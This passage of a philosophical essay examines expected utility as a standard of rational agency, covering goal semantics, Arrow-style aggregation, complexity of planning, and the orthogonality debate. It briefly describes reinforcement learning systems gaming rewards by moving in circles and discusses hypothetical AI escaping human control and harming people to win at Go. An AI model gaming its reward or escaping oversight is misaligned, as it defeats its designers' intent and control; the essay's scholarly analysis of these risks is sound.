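The 1-and-0 translation can also rank outcomes wrongly. *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) gives the example of a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes with bananas can differ in how long the monkey took to get them, how good the bananas are and whether it slipped on a peel along the way, and many of these outcomes are worse for the monkey than many without bananas. But if having bananas is worth 1 and not having them is worth 0, every outcome with bananas ranks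 above every outcome without them.

Wellman and Doyle propose a weaker reading, in which a goal is a condition that the agent prefers to its opposite, other things being equal. They divide each outcome into whether the condition *g* holds and a remainder *r*, which covers everything else the agent cares about. Then *g* is a goal if

$$(g, r) \succeq (\text{not-}g, r) \quad \text{for every } r$$

leaving out any remainder that can't occur both with *g* and without it. On-time delivery is a goal for the robot if, for any given battery level, state of the corridor and so on, delivering on time is at least as good as not doing so. This doesn't mean that every on-time delivery is better than every late one. Nor does achieving a goal always raise expected utility, since a robot that forces the lift doors to arrive by noon may do more harm than good.

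On this reading, what counts as a goal can depend on how outcomes are described. Wellman and Doyle imagine someone who prefers to wear a raincoat when out in the rain and prefers not to otherwise. If the description lists being out in the rain and wearing the coat as separate features, wearing the coat is not a goal, because she prefers it in only one of the two cases. But wearing the coat becomes a goal under a more contrived list of features, chosen so that putting on the coat leaves them all unchanged only if she is out in the rain. A better solution is to look for the deeper goal, which is staying dry.

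The definition also shows a fault in the common planning technique of splitting a goal with two parts into two subgoals and pursuing each separately. Having both shoes on can be a goal even when having the left shoe on is not, because wearing one shoe is worse than wearing none.

Several goals together produce only a partial ranking of outcomes. One outcome ranks at least as high as another if it meets every goal the other meets and everything else is the same. For the robot, meeting both goals is at least as good as meeting only one, which is at least as good as meeting neither. But the goals don't rank meeting only the parcel goal against meeting only the battery goal, so the robot can't use them to choose between routes A and B. Wellman and Doyle conclude that goals alone are an inadequate basis for rational action, though useful for focusing a search and determining when a planner should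 stop.

This gap differs from the one Thornley defends in his reply to the money pumps. Thornley's agent has no preference between the egg and the album, whereas Wellman and Doyle assume that the agent has a complete ranking that its goals only partly describe. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman later extended the approach to comparisons between any two propositions, which would let the office state that it prefers a punctual parcel to a charged battery, other things equal. That statement ranks the two outcomes but, as the weights of 2 and 3 show, it doesn't determine the route.

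### Combining goals without numbers

It is difficult to find a general method for turning such piecemeal preferences into one overall ranking. Suppose the robot has three goals and can take route C, D or E. Route C is the most likely to be punctual, followed by D and then E. For the battery the order is D, E, C, and for avoiding collisions it is E, C, D. If the majority of goals decides between each pair of routes, C beats D, D beats E, and E beats C. The robot's preferences are then circular, like those of the candidate for the professorship.

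This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with goals in place of voters. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, he showed that, except in the simplest cases, no procedure for combining individual preferences meets all of a short list of reasonable conditions.

Doyle and Wellman (1991), in *Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories*, adapted the theorem to default reasoning, in which a reasoner draws provisional conclusions from rules that have exceptions. They treat each rule as a criterion that ranks possible states of belief. Unlike Arrow's voters, a criterion may leave some options unranked. They then ask for a method of combination that meets five conditions:

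1. It produces a consistent overall ranking whatever the individual rankings are.
2. If some criterion strictly prefers X to Y and none strictly prefers Y to X, the overall ranking puts X above Y.
3. The overall ranking of X and Y depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
4. No single criterion always gets its way.
5. If any criterion ranks X against Y, the overall ranking does too.

No method meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. If a method meets the first three, one criterion overrides all the others among any options whose conflicts the method resolves. In practice this leaves a fixed order of priority, in which the second criterion counts only when the first ranks the options equally. Doyle and Wellman object that such an order is too rigid, because a criterion near the bottom can never outweigh one near the top, even if every other criterion favours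 the same option as the lower one.

Their proof concerns default rules and does not cover every set of goals. If each goal is either met or not met, a designer can rank outcomes by how many goals they meet, and this satisfies all five conditions. The circle among the three routes arises because probabilities of success distinguish more than two levels. *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (Doyle, 1992) describes an analogous result for combining an option's attributes, such as its speed and price, into a single utility. In the encyclopedia entry *Bounded Rationality*, Doyle (1998) expects any automatic method for resolving conflicts among piecemeal preferences to go wrong in some situations.

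Using numbers avoids this problem. The third condition lets a method use the fact that B is better than A for the battery, but not that the difference is 0.40 while A's advantage for the parcel is only 0.15. Doyle and Wellman explain that a method needs to compare the sizes of differences within each criterion and to compare one criterion with another. With both, a weighted sum works. But they doubt that designers would welcome this, since precise numbers are a burden to supply and people often have no clear intuition about what the numbers should be.

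### A utility function for any behaviour

Translation in the other direction starts with an agent's behaviour and looks for a utility function that fits it. One always exists. Suppose a robot drives in circles round the lobby until its battery is flat. Let *f* be its agent function (the table of inputs and actions), and let *h* be a complete history of what the robot observed and did. Then define

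$$U_f(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one that } f \text{ gives} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The circling robot gets utility 1 with certainty, so it maximises expected utility. A robot that breaks off to deliver a parcel gets 0. The same construction works for any other agent function. An even simpler construction gives every history the same utility, so that no action is better than any other.

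This is the triviality objection. In the 1992 survey, Doyle cites the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker and accepts that the basic theory of economic choice can rationalise essentially any behaviour. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem isn't trivial in this way, because it starts from preferences over all lotteries, including many that the agent never has to choose between. But an observer who sees only the robot's behaviour, and may explain it with any utility function, can't show that the robot is irrational.

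The objection is much weaker if there are limits on which utility functions count. One limit is to let utility depend only on results, such as where the parcel is and how much charge is left, and not on the movements that led to them. This excludes *U_f* for the circling robot, but a function that gives 1 to a flat battery and 0 to anything else would still make its behaviour optimal. The designer therefore also has to say which results are better, for example that more charge is always preferable, other things equal. Then if the robot could have stayed in its dock but circled the lobby and returned with less charge and nothing else changed, it has chosen badly under every remaining utility function. Setting these limits requires a judgement about what the agent may reasonably care about, as Gustafsson's answer to the finely divided outcomes did.

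An observer can also require that a function fitted to Monday's behaviour predict Tuesday's. *U_f* fails this test because it only copies the agent function, so an observer who has seen the robot in some situations can't use *U_f* to predict what the robot will do in others. But an observer who has worked out that the robot values punctuality three times as much as battery charge can predict which of two unfamiliar routes it will take.

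For artificial agents, a more direct solution is often to fix the utility function before the agent acts. Doyle distinguishes an artificial agent's preferences from those of its designer and users, and notes that a design error may make them differ. If the office has already written down how much it values deliveries, the circling robot scores badly, even if someone could later construct a function that fits its behaviour.

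The same problem arises when the standard is stated in terms of goals. *U_f* has only two values, so it corresponds to the goal of behaving exactly as *f* prescribes. The circling robot achieves that goal perfectly, so goals need the same kinds of limits as utility functions.

### Agents defined by the goals they can achieve

In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind fix a large class of goals in advance and require the agent to be competent at all of them. A basic goal requires the agent to reach one of a set of target states, which may include the agent's own action, either now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of basic goals to achieve in order, and its depth is the number of basic goals in the sequence. Some goals offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine through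 a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of such a goal is that of its longest sequence.

An optimal agent has the highest possible probability of achieving every goal in the class. Real agents fall short of this, so the paper defines a bounded goal-conditioned agent by a failure rate *δ* between 0 and 1 and a maximum goal depth *n*. Its policy *π*, the rule that takes the goal and the history so far and returns an action, must satisfy

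$$P(\psi \text{ achieved} \mid \pi, s_0) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \text{ achieved} \mid \pi', s_0)$$

for every goal *ψ* of depth at most *n*, where *s*₀ is the starting state and the maximum is over all possible policies. The failure rate is relative to the best that any agent could do. With *δ* = 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 81 per cent of the time if the best possible policy succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If a goal is so hard that the best policy succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, 18 per cent is enough.

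For any single goal, the definition amounts to the 1-and-0 utility function with some allowance for error. It needs no weights because the agent receives one goal at a time. The user can ask the delivery robot to meet both its goals, or either of them, but can't tell it that the parcel matters three times as much as the battery. To express a deadline or a period of maintenance, the user has to write a chain of conditions on successive steps, and each condition adds to the depth. The circling robot clearly doesn't meet the definition, because it does the same thing whatever goal it receives.

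The main theorem is that anyone who has the policy of such an agent can work out approximately how its environment behaves. Let *p* be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. For any agent that meets the definition with *n* greater than 1, there is a method that estimates *p* from the policy alone, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

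The method is to give the agent goals with two incompatible alternatives and observe which one it pursues. A competent agent's choice is evidence of which alternative is more likely to succeed, and a series of such choices narrows down the probability. Savage's theorem also derives probabilities from choices, but it assumes that the agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, whereas this method assumes only that the agent is good at reaching goals.

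For *p* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 at depth 51 and about 0.05 at depth 201. For rare events, the guarantee is much weaker relative to the probability. If the lift sticks 1 per cent of the time, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability, so an agent can meet the definition without having learned how often the lift sticks. The paper also proves that if an agent is competent only at goals it must achieve immediately after its first action, nothing useful about the probabilities can be inferred from its policy, even if the agent is optimal.

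The proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of the environment, that there are finitely many states, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The last assumption excludes permanent mistakes, such as smashing a parcel that cannot be replaced. The theorem shows that the agent function, or policy, contains enough information to reconstruct a model of the environment, but the agent program that produces the policy need not use such a model when it chooses an action.

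## The argument that expected utility leaves out substantive goals

Critics of expected utility conclude from cases like the robot that drops parcels down the lift shaft that a standard of rational agency also has to cover substantive goals, meaning what the agent is actually trying to achieve. (Herbert Simon's phrase "substantive rationality" means something else, the fitness of an action to goals already given.) The argument runs as follows:

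1. Expected utility theory constrains only the pattern of an agent's preferences.
2. Two agents can be equally coherent although only one of them achieves what it is for.
3. A measure of rational performance should tell those two agents apart.
4. So expected utility is not a sufficient measure of rational performance.

The conclusion follows from the premises, because a measure that depends only on the pattern of preferences must give two equally coherent agents the same result.

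### Two coherent robots

The first premise is true of the axioms themselves, which relate an agent's preferences to one another, whatever they are about. Savage's theorem adds that the agent's beliefs must obey the laws of probability. If utility is treated as strength of desire, the agent's choices must also fit its desires. None of these requirements rules out any particular goal.

The ordinary delivery robot and the reversed one illustrate the second premise. The reversed robot swaps the utilities of delivering a parcel on time and dropping it down the shaft. Suppose both robots can take the lift, take the ramp or drop the parcel down the shaft, and that dropping it never fails.

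| Action | Expected utility for the ordinary robot | Expected utility for the reversed robot |
|---|---|---|
| Take the lift | 92 | 2 |
| Take the ramp | 76 | 6 |
| Drop the parcel | 0 | 100 |

Each robot picks the action with the highest number in its own column, so neither makes a mistake by its own preferences, but only the ordinary robot delivers parcels.

A coherent agent can also have the right goal but badly mistaken beliefs. Suppose a third robot shares the office's preferences but is convinced that the ramp gets it there on time on 99 per cent of days, when the true figure is 70. It calculates an expected utility of 99.2 for the ramp, so it takes it and is late about three days in ten. Psychologists use "epistemic rationality" to mean how well beliefs fit the world, and Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *Normative and Descriptive Rationality*, count it as part of human rationality alongside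 success in getting what one wants. A measure that added goals to coherence would still need to take the accuracy of beliefs into account.

The phrase "what it is for" applies easily to a delivery robot, which the office bought to deliver parcels, and fairly easily to people in a job, such as a night porter or a surgeon. It is much harder to apply to a person as a whole. Somebody who spends her savings on a hopeless polar expedition isn't for anything, and a critic who calls her life a failure has to defend a view about what makes a life go well. So the second premise is easy to establish for artefacts and roles but contestable elsewhere.

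Most of the disagreement concerns the third premise. Anyone who thinks rationality is purely instrumental can reject it and call the reversed robot rational but useless. We already have words such as "useful", "safe" and "good" for what the robot lacks, and keeping them separate from "rational" lets us say that the robot reasoned well from a bad starting point.

The stuck lift showed that a rational agent can fail through bad luck, but that doesn't support this reply, because the third premise doesn't require a measure to reward luck. A measure could compare the robots' chances of delivering on time, which are 0.9 for the ordinary robot in the lift and 0 for the reversed one. The ordinary robot would then get a good mark even on the day the lift stuck.

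People also want such a measure for different purposes. An economist predicting what an agent will do, given its goals, has no use for a measure that ranks some goals above others, but an office choosing between two robots needs one that does. The term "rational performance" covers both purposes, but the third premise is plausible only when the purpose is to choose between agents.

### A performance measure from outside

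The main reply to the argument is that expected utility can be based on an outside performance measure, as in Russell and Norvig's definition, rather than on the agent's own preferences. If the office's scores match the ordinary robot's utilities, that robot has an expected score of 92 and the reversed robot has a score of 0. The office's scores therefore distinguish the two robots, as the third premise requires.

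When a designer specifies the utility function, the standard does constrain what the agent brings about, so the argument's first premise is false. The argument does succeed against the standard when utility is a summary of the agent's preferences.

A critic can rightly answer that the office supplied all the content. If it tested packaging and wanted parcels dropped from a height, the reversed robot would be the rational one. But this hardly favours a standard based on goals, because somebody has to supply those goals too.

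A more serious difficulty is that the designer's numbers may not capture what the designer wants. Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that video-game systems trained by reinforcement learning frequently find ways to collect reward without playing the game as intended, for example by moving in circles indefinitely. Stuart Russell calls the general difficulty the King Midas problem, after the king who was granted his wish that everything he touched turn to gold. Müller and Cannon repeat the name with approval.

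The original argument then applies to the score as it did to coherence. Two game-playing systems may score equally high even though only one plays the game. The designer can rewrite the reward, but to see that it needs rewriting, she has to know what she wanted apart from a high score. An outside measure gives content to the standard of rationality, but someone still has to compare that content with the substantive goal.

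### Does maximising utility make an agent ethical?

Besold and Uckelman have a different objection, that defining rationality as utility maximisation erases the distinction between acting rationally and acting ethically. They start from utilitarianism and related moral theories, which tell people to bring about as much good as possible. Maximising utility has no moral quality in itself, they say, but acquires one when we use it to judge whether somebody acted well or correctly. If rational behaviour is the same as utility-maximising behaviour, then in such a context nobody can act rationally but unethically, or ethically but irrationally. They conclude that we should reject the definition, since we want to keep the distinction. They propose calling agents that merely maximise utility "ethical" and reserving "rational" for something broader.

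An obvious objection is that this confuses two meanings of utility. In decision theory, a utility function represents one agent's preferences, whatever they are, whereas a utilitarian wants to maximise the welfare of everyone affected. Suppose a landlord who cares only about his own welfare would gain 10 units of it by evicting a tenant, who would lose 50 on the same scale. Evicting her maximises his utility but lowers total welfare by 40, so it is rational in the decision theorist's sense and wrong in the utilitarian's. The common scale is an extra assumption, because the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem gives no way to add different people's utilities together.

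Taken literally, the proposed label also has the odd implication that the reversed robot is ethical, because the robot always maximises its own utility function.

Judging an action correct is not always a moral judgment either. A chess player who turns a won position into a draw has made a mistake but hasn't wronged anybody. The step from "normative" to "ethical" therefore needs a separate argument, which the analogy with utilitarianism doesn't provide.

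The argument is stronger against a measure that a designer sets from outside. Suppose a hospital tries to build everything that matters morally into a robot's performance measure, including the interests of patients, staff and visitors. In the hospital's view, the robot's most rational action is then also the most ethical one, and nobody who accepts the measure can say that the robot acted rationally but wrongly. An outside measure answers the argument from substantive goals, but it can also cause the collapse that Besold and Uckelman fear if the designer intends it to settle every moral question. Few designers of delivery robots would claim to intend this.

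The two authors reply to a different objection, that many philosophers reject utilitarianism. If utilitarianism is false, they say, a robot that maximises utility may not be ethical, but then it is also unclear whether the robot is rational, because calling it rational would allow for agents that are rational and unethical. This is hard to square with their original complaint, half of which was that such agents become impossible. They add that they might happily admit that rationality entails being ethical, as long as there is more to rationality than that. They therefore end up defending a one-sided distinction, in which an agent can be ethical without being rational but perhaps cannot be rational without being ethical.

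Their second argument doesn't depend on ethics. Applied to people, the definition reduces human rationality to a few consistency conditions on preferences, which they say changes the meaning of the word beyond recognition. When we call somebody rational, we usually also mean that she can give reasons and respond to them. They cite the economist Tyler Cowen, who goes beyond instrumental rationality to ask whether we form our values sensibly and whether we have the right ones. This argument is close to the one from substantive goals and has the same strength and weakness. It describes ordinary usage well, but a decision theorist can accept the description and keep the narrower term for technical work.

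Besold and Uckelman favour judging artificial agents by how people actually reason, including their lapses, partly because unpredictable machines frighten users, who need to understand the machines they work with. They note that a perfectly rational machine would almost certainly fail a test of whether it could pass for human. They exempt the pocket calculator because nobody minds how it gets its results. The delivery robot seems more like a calculator than a colleague, so resemblance to human reasoning can hardly be the general standard.

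### Must a rational agent judge its own goals?

According to the argument from substantive goals, a measure of performance must include the right goals, but the agent doesn't have to work out what they are. The parcel robot can therefore meet the standard without considering whether parcels ought to reach the fourth floor. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that judging goals is part of rationality.

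Müller holds that a rational agent needs to reflect on which goals to pursue. It may ask which of its goals matters now, for instance whether to look for food or shelter, and which goals it should have at all. An agent can settle the first question with a utility function, which sets the trade-off between food and shelter. It can't settle the second without some further standard for judging utility functions. Müller thinks that without this reflection AI systems would not be moral agents, and that "machine ethics" would not deserve its name.

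Müller and Cannon used the same idea against a well-known argument that AI could destroy humanity. Its first premise is that AI may come to exceed human intelligence and escape human control. Its second is Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal (a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake). Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only by reading "intelligence" differently in each. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence greater than ours. The orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal, because a generally intelligent machine could reflect on its goal and drop it.

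Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go-playing program. According to the usual argument, it could realise that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but apparently not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary that the machine's insight should stop there. They also compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war.

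The general is a weaker example than it looks because she revises only a subgoal. She withdraws to help the war effort, which remains her final goal, and an expected utility maximiser would do the same. To support the stronger claim, Müller and Cannon need a case in which reasoning leads an agent to abandon a final goal. They rely on the observation that people sometimes examine their goals on ethical grounds, change them and act accordingly.

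### Replies from Häggström and Dung

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that all intelligence is instrumental. He grants that a highly intelligent machine could think about its final goal but argues that it would rarely change that goal. Suppose a machine that maximises the number of paperclips considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a criterion to compare the two, and its criterion is still the number of paperclips. Switching would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so the machine keeps its goal.

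The exceptions follow the same logic. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine threatens to destroy the paperclip maximiser, and every paperclip it comes across, unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser complies, the machine promises to create a permanent heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser rewrites its final goal because doing so yields the most paperclips.

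He has a similar answer about the Go program. The claim that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal, is false if "utility" just means games of Go won, and a more intelligent program would be less likely to believe it. If "utility" means something else, such as pleasure minus suffering, the program can accept the claim and remain indifferent to it.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't outgrow its interest in making paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had the final goal of maximising paperclips. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. But if we may redescribe every change of goal as the pursuit of a deeper goal, no observation could count against the claim that goals stay fixed, just as no behaviour can count against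 the claim that an agent maximises some utility function. Häggström admits that his answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

He also says that most of his reasoning would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would make it act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold, but the first and third have considerable support. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truth, and about 41 per cent towards the view that moral judgement brings motivation with it.

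Dung argues that even these views together wouldn't guarantee a moral machine. A machine might answer moral questions very well, and even write ethics papers, without being motivated to act on its answers. Philosophers who hold that moral judgement always motivates don't deny that such a machine could exist, but they say it isn't making genuine moral judgements. On their view, a machine that said "killing is wrong" and went on killing would be insincere or lack the concept of wrongness, but it would be just as dangerous.

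He applies the same distinction between ability and motive to Müller and Cannon. A machine may well be able to reconsider its goals but have no motive to change them. He gives two answers to the objection that people do change their goals. The first is that human final goals may be basic drives, such as for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. This makes "final goal" so narrow that it excludes religious vocations, political causes and careers, the goals people most often report changing after reflection.

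His second answer is better supported. Engineers can train a reinforcement learning system to maximise almost any reward very well, including a simple game score, so in these systems the goal and the skill vary independently. But Dung leaves open whether this extends to machines that can solve a wide range of real-world problems, since training such general abilities might work only with certain kinds of reward. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. Dung replies that Railton's evidence concerns moral ability, which a machine could have without caring about morality.

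Both replies fit a view usually associated with the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that reason finds the means to our ends but can't judge the ends themselves. On this view, it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Hume also held that a belief can't move anybody to act without some desire. One could reject this claim about motivation and still deny that reason ranks ends. In a passage that Müller and Cannon quote, Bostrom says that the orthogonality thesis can draw support from Hume's theory of motivation but doesn't presuppose it. Müller and Cannon contrast Hume with Immanuel Kant, who thought that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it.

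A Humean can accept that reasoning changes many of our goals. Somebody who wants to climb a mountain because she believes it is the highest in the country may lose interest when she learns that it is the third highest. Reasoning has changed what she wants by correcting a belief about how to satisfy a further desire. The dispute concerns only the ends that remain after all such corrections, and the human examples on either side rarely show whether an end was one of these. The dispute does not affect the parcel robots, because a Humean office can still score them on deliveries, and give the reversed robot zero, without claiming that the robot has reasoned badly.

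### Preferences and the reasons for them

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues extend the complaint about goals to the use of preferences as a target for AI systems. They call the prevailing approach "preferentist". According to this approach, human behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of preferences, rational agency means maximising expected utility, and a well-designed AI system satisfies the preferences of its user or the combined preferences of many people.

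They agree with Thornley about incomplete preferences, and also object that coherence is uninformative because any behaviour fits some utility function. Predicting what an advanced system will do therefore requires further assumptions about the utility functions it might have. This supports the first premise of the argument from substantive goals.

The objection they consider deeper is that expected utility belongs to instrumental rationality and leaves out what the sociologist Max Weber called value rationality. An agent can use it to choose means to what it values for its own sake, but it gives no guidance on how to value the lives of animals or whether a democracy may give up some equality for efficiency.

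Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences come from reasons and values, and that a utility function represents only the resulting preferences. Suppose two friends both prefer the first of two films, one because it is funnier and the other because it is shorter. Their preferences are the same, but they will disagree when offered a very long comedy. A system that has learned only what they chose can't predict this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose modelling human decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by separate values such as humour or health, then weighs these values against each other as far as she can, and finally decides. The second stage may not produce a complete ranking. The paper's example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to one that offers material security but no political freedom.

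For AI systems, they want standards that fit the system's social role and that the people affected have agreed on. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should meet the ideal of a good assistant. An assistant that helps its user forge a signature may satisfy the user's preferences perfectly and still be a bad assistant. These standards specify what an agent is for, which the second premise of the argument left to the designer, but they depend on an agreement that may be hard to reach.

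The criticism applies mainly to systems that act across many parts of somebody's life. In narrow settings such as buying groceries, planning a journey or doing mathematics homework, people will usually trade quality against cost or time against comfort, and a single numerical reward can represent their preferences well enough. Most parcel deliveries are of this kind.

Two publications build on this work. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adopts the "preferentist" label and adds that current methods for fine-tuning language models treat people's preferences as uniform and unchanging. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich (2026) repeats Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' observation that most widely used systems rest on the assumption that matching human preferences also means matching human values.

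Published defences of completeness, including Gustafsson's money-pump argument, address only the part of the case about incomplete preferences. They do not rebut the point about value rationality, because an agent with complete preferences can still rank outcomes badly.

Defenders of expected utility can also reply that it was never a theory of where values come from, and that a utility function can take account of promises, roles and social norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a version of the second point, since a utility function over whole histories can give weight to having kept a promise. An office could attach a large penalty to any history in which the robot reads the letters it carries. To decide whether the penalty applies to reading a postcard, the office would need to know why it had wanted the rule.

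## The argument that maximising costs too much computation

Even an agent with the right goals and a complete ranking of outcomes still has to find the action that does best by that ranking. Critics argue that this takes more computation than real agents can perform:

1. Maximising expected utility is intractable in realistic settings.
2. A standard of rationality must be one that agents can meet.
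3. So maximising expected utility is not the standard of rationality for real agents.

A problem is intractable if the computing time it needs probably grows faster than any polynomial in its size. If the time grows with the cube of the size, doubling the size multiplies the time by eight. If the time grows exponentially, adding one item may double it, so a faster computer lets you solve only slightly larger problems. The argument also assumes that if a problem is intractable, the agent can't solve it. That isn't always true, because an intractable problem can have many easy cases.

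### Counting the possibilities

Suppose a delivery robot can take any of ten actions at each step and plans 20 steps ahead. It has 10²⁰ sequences of actions to choose from, and a computer that evaluated a billion of them a second would need more than 3,000 years to evaluate them all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes a similar calculation by the philosopher John Pollock, in which somebody who makes 300 decisions in a week, each with only two options, has 2³⁰⁰ possible plans, more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe.

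Storage is a problem too. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz imagines a robot with beliefs and desires about 50 logically independent propositions, which he calls an absurdly small number. These propositions can be true or false in 2⁵⁰ combinations. Without further assumptions, the robot must store a probability and a utility for each combination. That is over two quadrillion numbers, or about 18 petabytes at eight bytes each.

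These figures prove less than they seem to, because an agent may not have to go through the possibilities one by one. Suppose the robot and its building can be in 1,000 states, and the robot always knows the current one. Suppose also that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the robot's action, and that the utility of a run is the sum of the rewards at each step. This is a Markov decision process, which dynamic programming solves by working backwards from the last step.

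With one step left, the robot only needs to know which action has the highest immediate reward in each state. That reward is the value of being in the state with one step to go. With two steps left, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the average value of the states it may lead to, weighted by probability. The same calculation works for three steps, then four, and so on back to the start:

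$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s') \Big]$$

Here *V_t(s)* is the value of being in state *s* at step *t*, *R(s,a)* is the immediate reward for action *a*, and *s'* runs over the possible next states. For each combination of 20 steps, 1,000 states and 10 actions, the computer adds up 1,000 terms, or about 2 × 10⁸ operations in total. At a billion operations a second, this takes a fifth of a second. A policy for this problem lists an action for every state at every step, so there are 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ policies, and the method finds the best one while examining only a tiny fraction of them.

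The same caution applies to a well-known figure from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he pointed out that an extremely fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check 140 independent beliefs for consistency. The figure comes from checking each of the roughly 1.4 × 10⁴² ways in which 140 beliefs can be true or false. But a program can rule out huge groups of these combinations at once, and modern programs often solve such problems with thousands of statements. To support the first premise, critics have to show that shortcuts like these don't work in general.

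### Planning with incomplete information

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the time or memory needed in the worst case grows with the size of the problem. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One example is whether a round trip through a list of cities can be shorter than 1,000 kilometres. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and it is NP-complete if it is also in NP. PSPACE contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time method solves NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problems, but nobody has proved it.

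*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) classifies planning problems by their computational complexity. If the agent always observes its state, a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time, although dividing the work among many processors probably won't speed it up dramatically. If the agent observes its state only partly, the problem is PSPACE-complete. If it observes nothing, the problem is NP-complete.

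An agent with no observations has an easier problem than one with a few. A blind robot needs only a fixed list of actions, and a computer can quickly work out how well any given list does. If the robot has a sensor that gives one of two readings after each action, and neither reading is enough to identify the state, the best action may depend on all the readings so far. A plan then needs an instruction for every series of readings the robot might get. A 20-step plan needs 1,048,575 instructions, and each further step roughly doubles the number.

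Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, even with unlimited computation before the robot is switched on, there is most likely no general way for it to carry out an optimal policy using only polynomial time and memory while it is running. This weakens the suggestion that habits and rules of thumb could let an agent maximise expected utility without calculating. They may do so in many situations, but a compact set of habits is unlikely to be enough for partly observed problems in general.

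Accepting a policy slightly worse than the best does not generally help either. According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, polynomial-time methods are unlikely to guarantee a policy within a constant factor or a constant amount of the best one. Designers can also limit the agent to policies small enough to store, but *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places the problem of finding the best small policy in a class between NP and PSPACE, so it is still intractable.

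The exception for fully observed problems assumes that the computer starts with a complete list of states. Designers usually describe a situation by its features, such as whether each door is open. Thirty yes-or-no features define over a billion states. If any action could lead to any state, the 20-step calculation with ten actions would take about 7,300 years at a billion operations a second. If each action had only two possible results, it would take about seven minutes, but 60 features would raise that to thousands of years. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* notes that for some very compact descriptions, an optimal policy provably cannot be computed in time polynomial in the size of the description. This result doesn't depend on the unproved beliefs about NP and PSPACE.

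### Working out the probabilities

To calculate an expected utility, the agent also needs the probability of each outcome given what it has observed. The most common way to organise these probabilities is a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which variables depend directly on which others, with a small table of probabilities for each variable. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, warm weather makes it more likely that a window is open and that people are out on the street. An open window is therefore evidence of people on the street, but it gives no further evidence to somebody who already knows it is warm. The network therefore needs to store only five probabilities instead of seven. The saving grows quickly with the number of variables. For 50 yes-or-no variables, each depending directly on at most three others, the network needs at most 400 numbers instead of about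 2⁵⁰.

A Bayesian network small enough to store can still be slow to use. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing exact probabilities from such a network is NP-hard, and in 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximating them is NP-hard too. An agent that always answers "0.5" is never wrong by more than 0.5, but Dagum and Luby's result means that, unless P equals NP, no deterministic polynomial-time method can guarantee a smaller fixed error bound once the agent has evidence to take into account.

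Some cognitive scientists model the mind as a Bayesian reasoner and answer that people only approximate the required computations. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, object that approximation alone doesn't make such models tractable. Their example is the search for the most probable explanation of some evidence. Suppose the lift hasn't come and the corridor is dark. The robot considers several hypotheses, such as a power cut, a lift fault and a broken lamp, and has to find the most probable combination of true and false hypotheses given what it has observed. This is NP-hard, and so is finding a combination whose probability is close to the highest.

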